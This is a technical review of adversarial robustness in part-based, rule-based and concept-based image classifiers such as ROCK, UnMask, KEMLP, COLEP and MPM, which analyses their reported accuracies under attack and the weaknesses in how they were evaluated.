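
One variant shrinks the 4-by-4 grid to a single cell, so the second stage receives how much of the image each part covers but not where the part is. Clean accuracy stayed at 83.9% and robust accuracy at 39.9%, and a 128-by-128 grid scored almost the same. The layout of the parts evidently adds little when the name of each part already contains the class. An even simpler variant drops the second network, adds up the scores of all the parts that belong to each class, and averages them over the image. Its best version scored 84.5% clean and 39.6% robust.

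A third variant does not use the part map to choose the label. The network produces the map and the label separately from the same internal features, so the map can be wrong without affecting the label. This model reached up to 86.1% accuracy on clean images, with 38.9% robust accuracy, about as good as the models that derive the label from the map. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to find parts during training, and making the label depend on those parts seems to add little.

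Giving the second stage the image as well as the map lowered clean accuracy to between 72.7% and 82.6%, depending on w, while robust accuracy stayed between 37.7% and 39.5%. Sitawarin and colleagues had expected that an attacker might bypass the segmenter and fool the small classifier directly. They had also considered the opposite argument, that adversarial training would teach the classifier to ignore the image if it was unhelpful. The results favour their first expectation, but they do not establish that attackers bypassed the segmenter, because the loss was mainly in clean accuracy.

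### Attacks on the map itself

A two-stage classifier gives an attacker a second target, so Sitawarin and colleagues designed attacks on the segmenter. The simplest ran PGD on a mixture of the segmentation and classification losses, to spoil both the map and the label. It was weaker than attacking the label alone, because changing pixels that do not affect the label uses up part of the perturbation budget. The downsampled Part-ImageNet model had an accuracy of 45.4% under ordinary PGD and 57.5% when the segmentation loss made up 90% of the mixture.

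Their other attacks had two steps, first perturbing the image to damage the map and then running ordinary PGD from that perturbed image. The first step pushed the map either to be as wrong as possible or towards the part map of an object from another class. The strongest of these attacks lowered accuracy to 44.0% for the downsampled model and 43.3% for the bounding-box model. AutoAttack, which does not target the map, lowered it to 39.4% and 39.2%.

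The results show no sign of gradient masking. Accuracy on Part-ImageNet fell below 2% when the perturbation budget grew to 32/255, and the downsampled model kept 71.0% accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses no gradients, far more than it kept under gradient-based attacks.

Without adversarial training, however, the part-based design gives no protection. AutoAttack reduced the two versions from clean accuracies of 95.2% and 95.4% to 0.0%, the same as the flat network. Attacks on the segmenter also cut its pixel accuracy, the share of pixels it labels correctly, to below 10%, compared with over 60% when adversarial training was used.

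When attacks on the adversarially trained models succeeded, the outlines of the parts and the boundary between object and background mostly survived, but the part labels changed. A quadruped's head and body, for example, might be labelled as a reptile's. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the surviving outlines account for the improved robustness, but their own ablations make that unlikely. A single-cell grid discards the outlines and works just as well, and training without part labels gives the same robust accuracy. An attacker also does not need to erase a part if relabelling it is enough to change the predicted class.

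All the part names come from one network and depend on the same prediction of what the object is, so they can change together. The design therefore departs from the original hope that an attacker would have to alter several independent features at once.

### Corruptions, backgrounds and texture

Part labels had clearer benefits when there was no adversarial attack. Sitawarin and colleagues trained each design ten times on Part-ImageNet, without adversarial training, and tested the resulting models on three kinds of unusual image.

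| Test | Flat | Downsampled | Bounding-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur, weather and other corruptions | 82.3% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Object on a background from another class | 58.6% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Object with its texture replaced | 40.6% | 44.7% | 45.7% |

The part-based models did better on all 15 types of corruption, with a gain of about 5 points on snow. The improvements are statistically significant and came with slightly higher clean accuracy. The background result fits the evidence from whole-object masks, since a network that has learned to separate an object from its surroundings should be harder to mislead with the wrong background. But AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of these same kinds of model to zero, so relying less on texture and background evidently makes a classifier more reliable on unusual photographs without making it resistant to attack.

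Adversarial training did not improve performance on any of the three tests. Among adversarially trained models, those with higher clean accuracy generally did better, and the part-based models kept their lead at almost every level of clean accuracy.

### How robust segmentation networks are

The robustness of the label depends on a segmenter, and researchers took some time to learn how to attack segmenters properly. Spoiling a whole segmentation means changing 100,000 or more pixel labels, rather than the single label an ordinary classifier produces. Early attacks did this so inefficiently that segmentation networks looked naturally robust.

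*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) explains why the early attacks fell short. They followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss summed over all pixels. Pixels that are already misclassified have the largest gradients, so the attacks concentrated on them and neglected pixels that were still classified correctly. With two possible labels, the gradient for a pixel is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 therefore has about ten times the influence of a correctly classified one with p = 0.9.

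A test called SEA combines three attacks designed to reduce or remove the influence of pixels the model already misclassifies. It also starts with twice the permitted budget and shrinks the perturbation in stages, which helps it avoid getting stuck. SEA reduced the pixel accuracy of DDC-AT, an earlier segmenter trained to be robust, to 0.2% at a budget of only 2/255. An older attack had left it at 3.9%.

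*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) makes the weighting adjustable by multiplying each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q), where the attacker chooses q. With q = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy attack. With q = 0, the weight is p, and the safe pixel in the example above has about nine times the influence of the one already misclassified. No single value of q worked best everywhere, so the attack moves q from −2 to 1 as it runs, concentrating first on the safest pixels. On one robust segmenter at 12/255, it cut pixel accuracy to 30.7%, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary cross-entropy attack.

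Given these findings, the 60% pixel accuracy that Sitawarin and colleagues measured with PGD probably overstates the segmenter's robustness if they used the usual cross-entropy loss on the pixels. Their two-step attacks may have had a weak first step for the same reason. The robust accuracies for the label are less affected, because AutoAttack targets the label directly and does not need to change the predicted part at every pixel.

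Properly trained segmenters do have some robustness. Croce and colleagues got better results, with up to six times less training, by starting adversarial training from a classifier that was already robust on ImageNet. On PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, their segmenter had 92.7% pixel accuracy on clean images and 71.7% under SEA at 8/255. On ADE20K, which has many more kinds of object, the same design had 70.5% and 26.4%. Matyasko and colleagues' newer attack, used alone, left the two models at 72.8% and 27.5%, so it has not overturned these results.

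However, pixel accuracy overstates how well a segmenter performs, because large areas of background are easy to label correctly. Intersection over union is a stricter measure that divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover together. Under SEA, the average across classes fell from 75.2% to 34.6% on PASCAL-VOC and from 31.7% to 4.9% on ADE20K.

The robustness that segmenters retain under attack is mostly on background pixels, which are of little use to a part-based classifier. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten different attacks on 22 supposedly robust segmenters and kept the most damaging result for each image. Segmenters trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images had almost no robustness left. A larger model from Croce and colleagues still labelled 70.6%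 of all pixels correctly, but only 55.5% of object pixels. The overall figure is higher because background makes up 74% of the pixels. The attacks often deleted small objects and left large ones partly intact. Parts are smaller than the objects they belong to, so a beak or a number plate is likely to be among the first things a segmenter loses.

The accuracy of ordinary segmenters has improved faster than their robustness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 of them and found that ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely. They did slightly better under ℓ2 attacks, where the more accurate ones tended to be more robust.

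*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that robustness has received less attention in segmentation than in image classification. Randomised smoothing can still certify a segmentation map pixel by pixel, abstaining on any pixel where the vote is too close. Testing every pixel at once creates many chances for a false guarantee, and *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* describes the correction this requires. By the composition theorem, a certified part map would also certify the label, but only if the second stage gave the same label whatever the values of the uncertified pixels.

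### A re-test on the full ImageNet

Li and colleagues came closest to an independent replication in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, where they rebuilt the two-stage design for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They labelled the parts of 100 images per class by hand and used a segmenter to label the rest. They trained a flat ResNet-50 and the two-stage model adversarially at a budget of 4/255, then ran AutoAttack on 10,000 test images.

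| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 25.6 million | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage | 60.9 million | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |

The large improvement in clean accuracy has disappeared, and the gains in robust accuracy are about the size of the statistical uncertainty. The two-stage model also needs more than twice as many weights, because its map has a channel for each of 3,308 kinds of part. The map was small with 11 broad classes, but it grows with every class that has its own parts.

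Li and colleagues did not investigate why the advantage shrank, and several things changed at once. Their flat network was a strong baseline, better on average than the earlier robust ResNet-50 models they compared it with. Most of their part maps were machine-made, although that did little harm in the original experiments. The amount of training data also differed, but doubling it on Part-ImageNet had left the part-based model with a lead of more than 9 points in clean accuracy. The finer labels are a plausible cause. Knowing that an animal has a quadruped's head and body is enough to classify it when "quadruped" is one of 11 possible answers, but it does not help to choose between a hundred breeds of dog. If each breed had its own head label, the segmenter would have to tell the breeds apart, which would be just as hard and as vulnerable to attack.

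## Judging parts by written rules

Sitawarin and colleagues used a small trained network to turn a part map into a label. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROCK, a classifier that instead uses a list of rules, such as that a bird's head joins its torso. The idea comes from Biederman's recognition-by-components theory. To make ROCK label a bird as a cat, an attacker has to produce cat parts that touch in the right way.

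### How ROCK scores a class

ROCK starts with a segmentation network, a slightly modified ResNet-50, which divides the image into a 28-by-28 grid and gives each cell a probability for every part and for the background. As in the part-map classifiers, each part belongs to one class.

ROCK then makes a separate map for each class. On the bird map, a cell counts as background if its background probability is at least as high as the combined probability of all the bird parts. Otherwise, it is labelled as the most likely bird part. This comparison doesn't involve other classes, so the same cell can be a bird's head on one map and a cat's head on another.

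On each map, ROCK keeps the largest connected piece of each part and discards the rest as probable errors. If two pieces touch, and the class has a rule that those parts should join, the rule matches. Its confidence P_r is the sum of the part probabilities over all the cells in the two pieces. The score of class c is

S_c = [ Σ over r of N_r · m_r · P_r ] / [ Σ over r of N_r ]

Here r runs over the rules for the class, m_r is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if not, and N_r is the number of times that link occurs in the training set. Links that are rare in the training images therefore have little effect on the score. ROCK chooses the class with the highest score. The network trains on part labels alone, and ROCK uses the rules only when it classifies an image.

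Suppose the bird rules are head–torso, which occurs 80 times in training, and torso–leg, which occurs 20 times. The cat rules are head–torso (75 times) and torso–tail (25 times). In a photograph of a bird, the probabilities add up to 32 over the bird's head, 90 over its torso and 6 over its leg, and the pieces touch. Head–torso therefore has a confidence of 32 + 90 = 122 and torso–leg has 90 + 6 = 96, so the bird scores (80 · 122 + 20 · 96) / 100 = 116.8. The cat map has only a faint head and torso, with a combined confidence of 10, so the cat scores 75 · 10 / 100 = 7.5.

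An attacker who adds scattered patches of cat to this image gains little, because ROCK ignores all but the largest piece of each part. The attacker can instead turn a thin strip of cells between the bird's head and torso into background. This breaks the main rule and lowers the bird's score to about 19.2, even though nearly every cell still has the right part. Raising the cat's confidence from 10 to 26 then gives the cat a score of 19.5, so ROCK classifies the image as a cat.

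### Five attacks on ROCK

Ordinary PGD stalls on the yes-or-no matching step, so Li and colleagues designed five attacks that avoid it. Four of them target the segmentation network and try to change the part in every cell:

- to anything but the correct part;
- to the part in the same place in another image;
- to background;
- to a random part, so that no large pieces survive.

The fifth attack follows the score formula with the matching step left out.

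The tests of ROCK used Pascal-Part-C, which has 8,609 images in ten classes, and PartImageNet-C, which has 20,509 images in 125 classes. On Pascal-Part-C at a perturbation budget of 1/255, accuracy under the five attacks ranged from 28.2% to 36.5%, and the fifth attack was the strongest. On a toy task of telling faces from bodies, the fifth attack was the weakest, so no single attack is a reliable test.

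For AutoAttack, they supplied the gradient from whichever of the five attacks had worked best. The table shows the results without adversarial training. The middle column gives results for ROCK's own network trained as an ordinary classifier.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ROCK's network, flat | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-C, clean | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Pascal-Part-C, 1/255 | 2.9% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
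| Pascal-Part-C, 2/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| PartImageNet-C, clean | 62.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| PartImageNet-C, 0.5/255 | 19.3% | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| PartImageNet-C, 1/255 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% |

ROCK does better in every row, but these perturbation budgets are tiny. At a quarter of the usual 8/255, ROCK already misclassifies about 19 out of 20 Pascal-Part-C images.

ROCK also gains from adversarial training, for which Li and colleagues used the random-part attack. With the standard PGD method, ROCK scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 26.8% against 25.4% on Pascal-Part-C and 11.8% against 10.5% on PartImageNet-C. The lead grew with a stronger version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training and averages them over time. ROCK then reached 31.7% against 26.3% on Pascal-Part-C and 17.3% against 11.5% on PartImageNet-C, with slightly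 higher clean accuracy on both. ResNeXt-101, a larger flat network, reached 14.2% on PartImageNet-C, but ROCK reached 20.4% when built on a version of that network.

### Whether the rules only hide the gradient

In *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), Li and colleagues objected that ROCK's robustness might have been overestimated because its matching step has no usable gradient. The objection carries some weight because Xiao Li is the first author of both papers. Its effect on ROCK's advantage depends on how much of that advantage comes from the rules, which an ablation in the original paper helps to estimate. All figures below are for Pascal-Part-C under 40-step attacks.

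| Version | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat classifier, same network | 80.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Segments whole objects, no rules | 82.2% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Segments parts, no rules | 84.8% | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| Parts and rules, all rules equal | 81.1% | 27.5% | 8.1% |
| Full ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% | 8.6% |

Without the rules, the score is the sum of the probabilities for each class, which an attacker can differentiate. At 1/255, this version accounts for 14 of the 23 points that ROCK gains over the flat classifier, so the objection does not apply to those 14. Segmenting whole objects provides 9 of them, much as whole-object masks provided most of the benefit of part labels in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments. At 2/255, however, nearly all of the gain appears only when the rules are added. The rules also lower clean accuracy by about 4 points, and weighting them by how often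 each link occurs makes hardly any difference. On PartImageNet-C the rules matter less, raising accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% at 0.5/255 and from 8.8% to 10.7% at 1/255.

The five attacks seem to have missed some successful perturbations. AutoAttack lowered ROCK's accuracy on Pascal-Part-C at 1/255 by a further 4.9 points, but ResNet-50's by only 0.6. Li and colleagues also reported the result of the single strongest attack for each test, but an attacker who tried all five on each image and kept any success could lower accuracy further. None of the five concentrates on the joins between parts, where the example above suggests ROCK is weakest.

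Li and colleagues addressed the missing gradient by running three attacks that work without access to it. SPSA and NES estimate the gradient by measuring how the score responds to small random changes in the image, using about 5,000 queries per image. RayS uses only the final label. At 8/255 on Pascal-Part-C, ROCK kept 52.3% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 10.7% for ResNet-50.

This result is much less reassuring than it looks, because gradient-based attacks had reduced ROCK's accuracy to 8.6% at a quarter of that budget. Perturbations designed on the flat version of ROCK's network, without access to ROCK, also did more damage than SPSA, reducing accuracy to 27.1% at 8/255. One likely reason for SPSA's poor performance is that its random changes were only about 0.25/255. Changes that small rarely create or remove a link between parts, so the estimated gradient fails to capture the effect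 of the rules, as the exact gradient does. RayS doesn't have this problem, but it still left ROCK with 22.5% accuracy at 4/255.

None of this proves that ROCK masks its gradient. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, but here the gradient-based attacks were stronger. The accuracies at 1/255 and 2/255 are still upper bounds on ROCK's robust accuracy, and an attack that replaces the yes-or-no match with a smooth approximation could reduce the part that depends on the rules.

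It is also unclear how much the human knowledge in the rules contributes. Li and colleagues also used an unsupervised method to divide objects into unnamed parts, and turned any link found in 90% of a class's images into a rule. They tested this on 45 classes for which the method gave reasonable parts. At a perturbation of 0.5/255, ROCK scored 35.0% with these parts and 37.6% with human part labels and rules, while ResNet-50 scored 27.3%. Clean accuracy was 8 points lower with the unnamed parts than with the human-labelled ones.

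### Comparing a label with the parts

Rules can also serve as a check on an ordinary classifier. UnMask, which Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UnMask*, proposed, runs a flat classifier and a separate part detector on the same image. It looks up the parts that the predicted label should have and compares them with the parts that the detector found, using the Jaccard similarity:

s = (number of parts in both lists) / (number of parts in either list)

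If 1 − s reaches a chosen threshold, UnMask flags the image as an attack and switches to the label whose part list fits best. When a perturbed image of a bicycle gets the label "bird", for example, the detector may still find a wheel, a frame and pedals. A bird has none of these, so s is zero.

In the best case that Freitas and colleagues highlight, UnMask caught 96.75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.66% of normal images. Half of the images in that test were attacks. If only 10 in 10,000 were attacks, UnMask would catch about 10 and raise about 965 false alarms. The task was also easy because its three classes shared few parts. Detection got worse when the classes had more parts in common. The part lists for cats and dogs, for instance, both include ears, eyes, a head, a nose and paws. Freitas and colleagues argue that confusing a cat with a dog often matters little, and that a designer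 can choose classes that share few parts.

UnMask's corrected labels were right on 78% to 85% of images under PGD at 8/255 with ResNet-50, compared with 51% to 71% for adversarial training. But the comparison is uneven, because the attacker in these tests knew everything about the flat classifier and nothing about UnMask. In adversarial training the classifier is itself the defence, so the attacker knew everything about the defence too.

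An adaptive attacker would use the gradients of the classifier and the part detector together. The detector is Mask R-CNN, a standard neural network, and Freitas and colleagues did not train it adversarially. Ordinary segmentation networks fail almost completely under perturbations of 8/255, so there is little reason to expect this detector to resist the attack.

The attacker wouldn't have to stop the detector from finding the bicycle's parts. Suppose the bird list has six parts and the detector correctly finds three bicycle parts. If the attacker makes it report three bird parts as well, s rises from zero to 3/9, or 0.33, which may be enough to pass. Without such a test, UnMask's figures measure only how well part detectors withstand perturbations meant for a different network.

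### Weighing detectors against one another

UnMask treats every part equally and assumes the detector is always right. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) presents KEMLP, a system that instead learns how much to rely on each detector. It combines a main classifier with detectors for features such as a road sign's shape and lettering, and it has two kinds of rule. Permissive rules infer the label from a feature (if the sign reads "STOP", it is a stop sign), while preventive rules give a feature that the label requires (if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon).

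For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", the probability of an answer o is proportional to

exp( b_o + w · [o agrees with the main classifier] + Σ over rules k of w_k · [o satisfies rule k] )

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, b_o is a constant for each answer, and training sets the weights. Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2, the octagon rule has a weight of 3, and b_o is the same for both answers. An attacker makes the main classifier label a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, but the octagon detector correctly finds no octagon. "Yes" totals 2 because it matches only the main classifier's label, and "no" totals 3 because it satisfies only the rule. The probability of "yes" is e² / (e² + e³), or about 27%, so KEMLP rejects the false label.

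If the detector does find an octagon, both answers satisfy the rule, so the rule has no effect. A preventive rule can therefore only count against a label, and a permissive rule only in favour of one.

Gürel and colleagues prove that many mediocre detectors can make up for a main classifier that fails under attack. In the simplest case, the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n detectors of each kind. Let t be the chance that a detector's evidence points towards the correct answer when it should, and f the chance that it points towards the wrong one. Then

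average accuracy on clean and attacked images ≥ 1 − exp( −2n(t − f)² )

With t = 0.8, f = 0.3 and ten detectors of each kind, the bound is 99.3%.

The proof assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently, given the true label and whether there is an attack. This assumption failed in the experiments with error-correcting codes. If one perturbation can mislead all the octagon detectors at once, adding more of them doesn't help.

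Even with independence, the condition that guarantees an improvement over the main classifier is demanding. For a classifier that is 100% accurate on clean images and 5% accurate under attack, with t and f as above, the paper's simplified condition requires 15 detectors of each kind. This condition is sufficient, so fewer detectors may be enough in practice.

The experiments used 12 types of German road sign. The table gives accuracy for the main classifier alone, then for KEMLP.

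| Main classifier | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% / 98.3% | 43.1% / 71.8% | 13.5% / 48.9% |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 93.7% / 96.8% | 71.8% / 81.6% | 43.2% / 59.2% |
| Adversarially trained at 16/255 | 84.5% / 94.7% | 71.9% / 85.6% | 56.0% / 68.0% |

The gains are large, and the detectors also restore most of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. In a test with stickers on stop signs, KEMLP raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. However, all the figures in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests it used only about 40 images.

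However, these figures come from attacks that used full access to the main classifier but did not target the detectors. Eykholt and colleagues' colour extractor likewise looked more robust against attacks aimed at another network than against changes chosen to fool the extractor itself. Gürel and colleagues ran a better test by attacking a network trained to imitate the whole of KEMLP, but the strength of such an attack is limited by how closely the network imitates KEMLP.

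The weights also depend on how common the designer expects attacks to be. Gürel and colleagues used different values of this expected frequency for stickers, small perturbations and natural corruptions, but a real defender would have to choose a value without knowing which attack was coming. With the value fixed at one half for all 46 attacks, KEMLP still beat the main classifiers.

### Guarantees for detectors and rules together

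A certificate can do without the independence assumption. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, had already shown how to build one by certifying each detector and then finding the worst that the rules could do with the results. If a smoothed detector gives a probability p, a perturbation of ℓ2 size C can move it only within the range

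Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ ) to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With p = 0.9 and C = σ, the range is 0.61 to 0.99. The second step bounds the final probability when every detector takes the worst value in its range. It doesn't matter whether the detectors fail together, because the bound already allows for it. The price is that the bound may be loose, since no single perturbation may be able to push every detector to its worst value.

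The second step is also hard to compute. The rules form a Markov logic network, a probability model that makes a combination of answers more likely the more weighted rules it satisfies. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of such a network is at least as hard as computing its probabilities, which is intractable in general. Their method therefore bounds the worst case instead of computing it exactly, and still assumes the network is small or simple enough for exact calculation.

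The method was tested on 18 kinds of primate from ImageNet, with 25 detectors trained, one for each kind and one for each of seven groups such as "ape" and "monkey". Under the rules, for example, a gorilla is a great ape, and nothing is both a monkey and a lemur. The table shows the share of yes-or-no decisions certified as correct, with σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 budget | Detectors attacked | Without rules | With rules |
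|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 47.6% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 47.4% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 46.4% | 55.8% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 16.8% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 16.1% | 43.5% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 15.8% | 26.2% |

The second column depends on the strong assumption that an attack changes the input to only some of the detectors. All 25 receive the same image, so an attacker who changes the pixels affects every one of them. The guarantee for "10% attacked" holds only if the other 90% see the original image, as they might if each had its own camera. At a budget of 0.5, the benefit of the rules shrinks from 35 points to 9 as the attacked share rises from 10% to 50%, the largest share tested. Yang and colleagues did attack every detector in a separate test on stock-market news, where the rules raised the certified share from 94.7% to 100% at a medium attack strength. But they changed the detectors' confidence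 scores directly, so the result doesn't correspond to any budget for changes to the text.

The rules have the same gap as Eykholt and Prakash's road-sign features. If an attacker completely fools the gorilla detector, the rules cannot distinguish gorillas from orangutans and chimpanzees, which are also great apes.

Later systems mostly made the reasoning faster. *CARE* (2022) used a graph neural network to approximate the Markov logic network, and certified the result with randomised smoothing. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) point out that such approximations introduce errors, so *COLEP* uses probabilistic circuits, which are graphs of sums and products that can calculate the required probabilities exactly in one pass.

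COLEP also changes what the certificate covers. It returns a set of possible labels instead of one, using conformal prediction, which sizes the set to contain the right label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. This frequency normally holds only if new images resemble the ones used for calibration, which attacked images do not. Kang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the frequency under ℓ2 perturbations, and report higher certified values than earlier methods on road signs, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of animal photographs. This guarantee is weaker than a certified label, because a set that includes every label always contains the right one.

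Their own road-sign example makes it easy to see how much depends on the detectors. An attacker has pushed the probability of "stop sign" to 0.9 for a speed-limit sign, but the octagon detector still gives 0. With a weight of w on the rule that stop signs are octagons, the corrected probability is

0.9 / (0.1 · e^w + 0.9)

The rule overturns the false label only if e^w is greater than 9, which means w must be above about 2.2. With w = 3, the false label's probability falls to 0.31. But if the same perturbation also raises the octagon detector's output from 0 to 0.5, the probability is 0.83, and at an output of 1 the rule has no effect. An attacker can therefore keep the false label by raising the detector's output only partway.

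### Tolerating a few wrong attributes

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) removes the main classifier, so the label depends only on attributes such as colour and shape. A neural network estimates the probability of each attribute value, and a probabilistic circuit estimates how likely each label is for each combination of values. Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can change the label probabilities by no more than the sum of the worst changes in the individual attributes. If an attacker can shift each of three attributes by at most 0.1, the label probabilities can shift by at most 0.3.

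The circuit therefore adds no weakness of its own, which is a probabilistic form of the composition theorem. The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent given the image, but not that they fail independently under attack, because it adds up the worst cases. This sum also makes the bound looser with every attribute the designer adds.

The improved version, RNPC, tolerates a few wrong attributes. It finds d, the smallest number of attributes by which typical examples of any two classes differ, and accepts up to r errors, where r is (d − 1)/2 rounded down. A no-entry sign, for example, is red, round and has a slash. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "red" to 0.3, while "round" and "slash" stay at 0.9. The exact combination then has a probability of 0.3 · 0.9 · 0.9 ≈ 0.24. If r is 1, RNPC counts every combination with at most one error towards the no-entry sign, which brings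 the total to 0.86.

This is the decoding rule of an error-correcting code, so the method tolerates no errors if even one pair of classes differs in only one or two attributes. Chen and Zhao also prove that tolerating errors can reduce accuracy on clean images. Their proof that RNPC is more robust compares upper limits on the damage an attack can do, so it doesn't show how much damage an actual attack would do to either version.

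In their experiments, RNPC was more robust than other concept bottleneck models, which also predict named attributes first and then use only those to predict the label. But their attacks targeted the attributes rather than the label. Sitawarin and colleagues had already found that such indirect attacks were weaker than attacks on the label. An attacker who targeted the label through the whole of RNPC would look for the r + 1 attributes that are easiest to change together.

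Researchers have since questioned the protection more directly. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) targets rules about concepts. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) notes that people commonly assume an explicit layer of concepts makes a system harder to manipulate, and examines this assumption for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training. Many of the systems it considers learn their concepts only from the final answers, without labels for the concepts. This training doesn't guarantee that the "octagon" detector responds to octagons, so a rule about octagons may not constrain an attacker as its wording suggests.

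## Using part labels only during training

ROCK and the part-map classifiers run their part detectors every time they classify an image. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2024, extended in January 2026), Li and colleagues use part labels only during training. They train an ordinary classifier to find parts as well as classify the image, then delete the layers that output the parts. The finished model is a standard ResNet-50 that maps pixels directly to one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

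Earlier part-based classifiers stayed small partly because few datasets had part labels. *PartImageNet*, published in 2022, attributes this shortage to the difficulty and cost of outlining parts. Animals make up 118 of the 158 classes in its dataset, which Sitawarin and colleagues used. A later dataset, PACO, has many more outlines but only 75 kinds of object.

The other obstacle was model size. ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 3,300 kinds of part in total, and giving each kind its own channel more than doubled the size of the two-stage classifier on the full ImageNet.

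### Outlining parts in 100,000 photographs

For PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues took 100 training images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They reused PartImageNet's part outlines for 90 classes, and 50 annotators spent a total of about 8,000 hours outlining parts for the other 910. The dataset has 406,364 outlines. At that pace, about five minutes per new image, annotating all 1.3 million ImageNet training images would take more than 100,000 hours.

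Li and colleagues also had to decide what the parts of each object are. Most four-legged animals have a head, a body, feet and a tail, but the parts of other objects are less obvious. They looked first in Wikidata, a public database, which divides a hammer into a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear answer, volunteers named the parts that mattered to them in recognising the object. For a ram, for example, the volunteers added horns to the usual four parts.

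The aim was to label three to eight parts per object, which sometimes meant inventing parts. A maraca has only a head and a stick, so the stick was divided into a joint and a handle. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal was labelled as one part. Li and colleagues report that 46% of images have only one or two part masks, although the totals imply an average of four. These figures are consistent only if the first counts kinds of part rather than individual masks, so that a car's wheels count once. Either way, many of the labels are not much finer than an outline of the whole object.

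To keep the outlines consistent, one annotator handled all 100 images of a class. Inspectors then checked ten of them and sent the whole class back if two failed.

### Side branches that disappear after training

The hand-drawn outlines cover only about one training image in 13, so Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on them and used it to label the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues had done much the same on a smaller scale. Every training image already has a class label, so Li and colleagues could discard any predicted part that belongs to another class, such as a bird's head in a photograph of a cat. This filter raised the network's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding parts and outlining them accurately, from 37.2 to 40.7, which leaves the machine-made labels useful but far from perfect.

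The classifier, called the Multi-scale Part-supervised Model (MPM), uses ResNet-50, which represents an image on progressively coarser grids. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last three grids have 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells. MPM adds a small side branch at each of these three grids to predict whether each cell shows background or an object part, and which part.

The finer grids can show small parts, such as a beak, that disappear on the 7-by-7 grid. However, the finer grids come from earlier layers, which detect only fairly simple patterns that may not be enough to tell a beak from a claw. MPM therefore has links that pass information from the coarser grids back to the finer ones. The branches and links have about 4.5 million weights in total.

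The training loss adds the errors on the parts to the error on the label:

L = L_cls(x*, y) + λ · (1/3) · Σ over i of L_seg(gᵢ(x*), Mᵢ)

L_cls is the usual classification loss on the label y. The sum runs over the three grids, where gᵢ(x*) is the part map that branch i predicts and Mᵢ is the correct map, shrunk to the same size. L_seg is a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to cells the branch already labels confidently and correctly. Li and colleagues set λ, the weight of the part losses, to 1.

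Two steps of PGD at 4/255, aimed only at the class label, produce the perturbed image x*, and the branches have to find the right parts in it. Training on their errors also adjusts the weights of the shared layers, so these layers learn to encode where the heads and wheels are. After training, Li and colleagues delete the branches and keep the shared layers.

### A gain of about one point

Li and colleagues trained the same network with and without part labels, using the same settings, and ran AutoAttack on 10,000 ImageNet images.

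| Test | Without part labels | MPM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.1% | 67.8% | 0.7 |
| ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% | 1.0 |
| ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 attack, budget of 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% | 2.7 |
| ℓ1 attack, budget of 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 1.2 |
| Average of the four attacks | 19.3% | 20.8% | 1.5 |

The ℓ1 budget caps the sum of the changes to all the colour values. Both networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, so the largest gain is against a kind of attack not used in their training.

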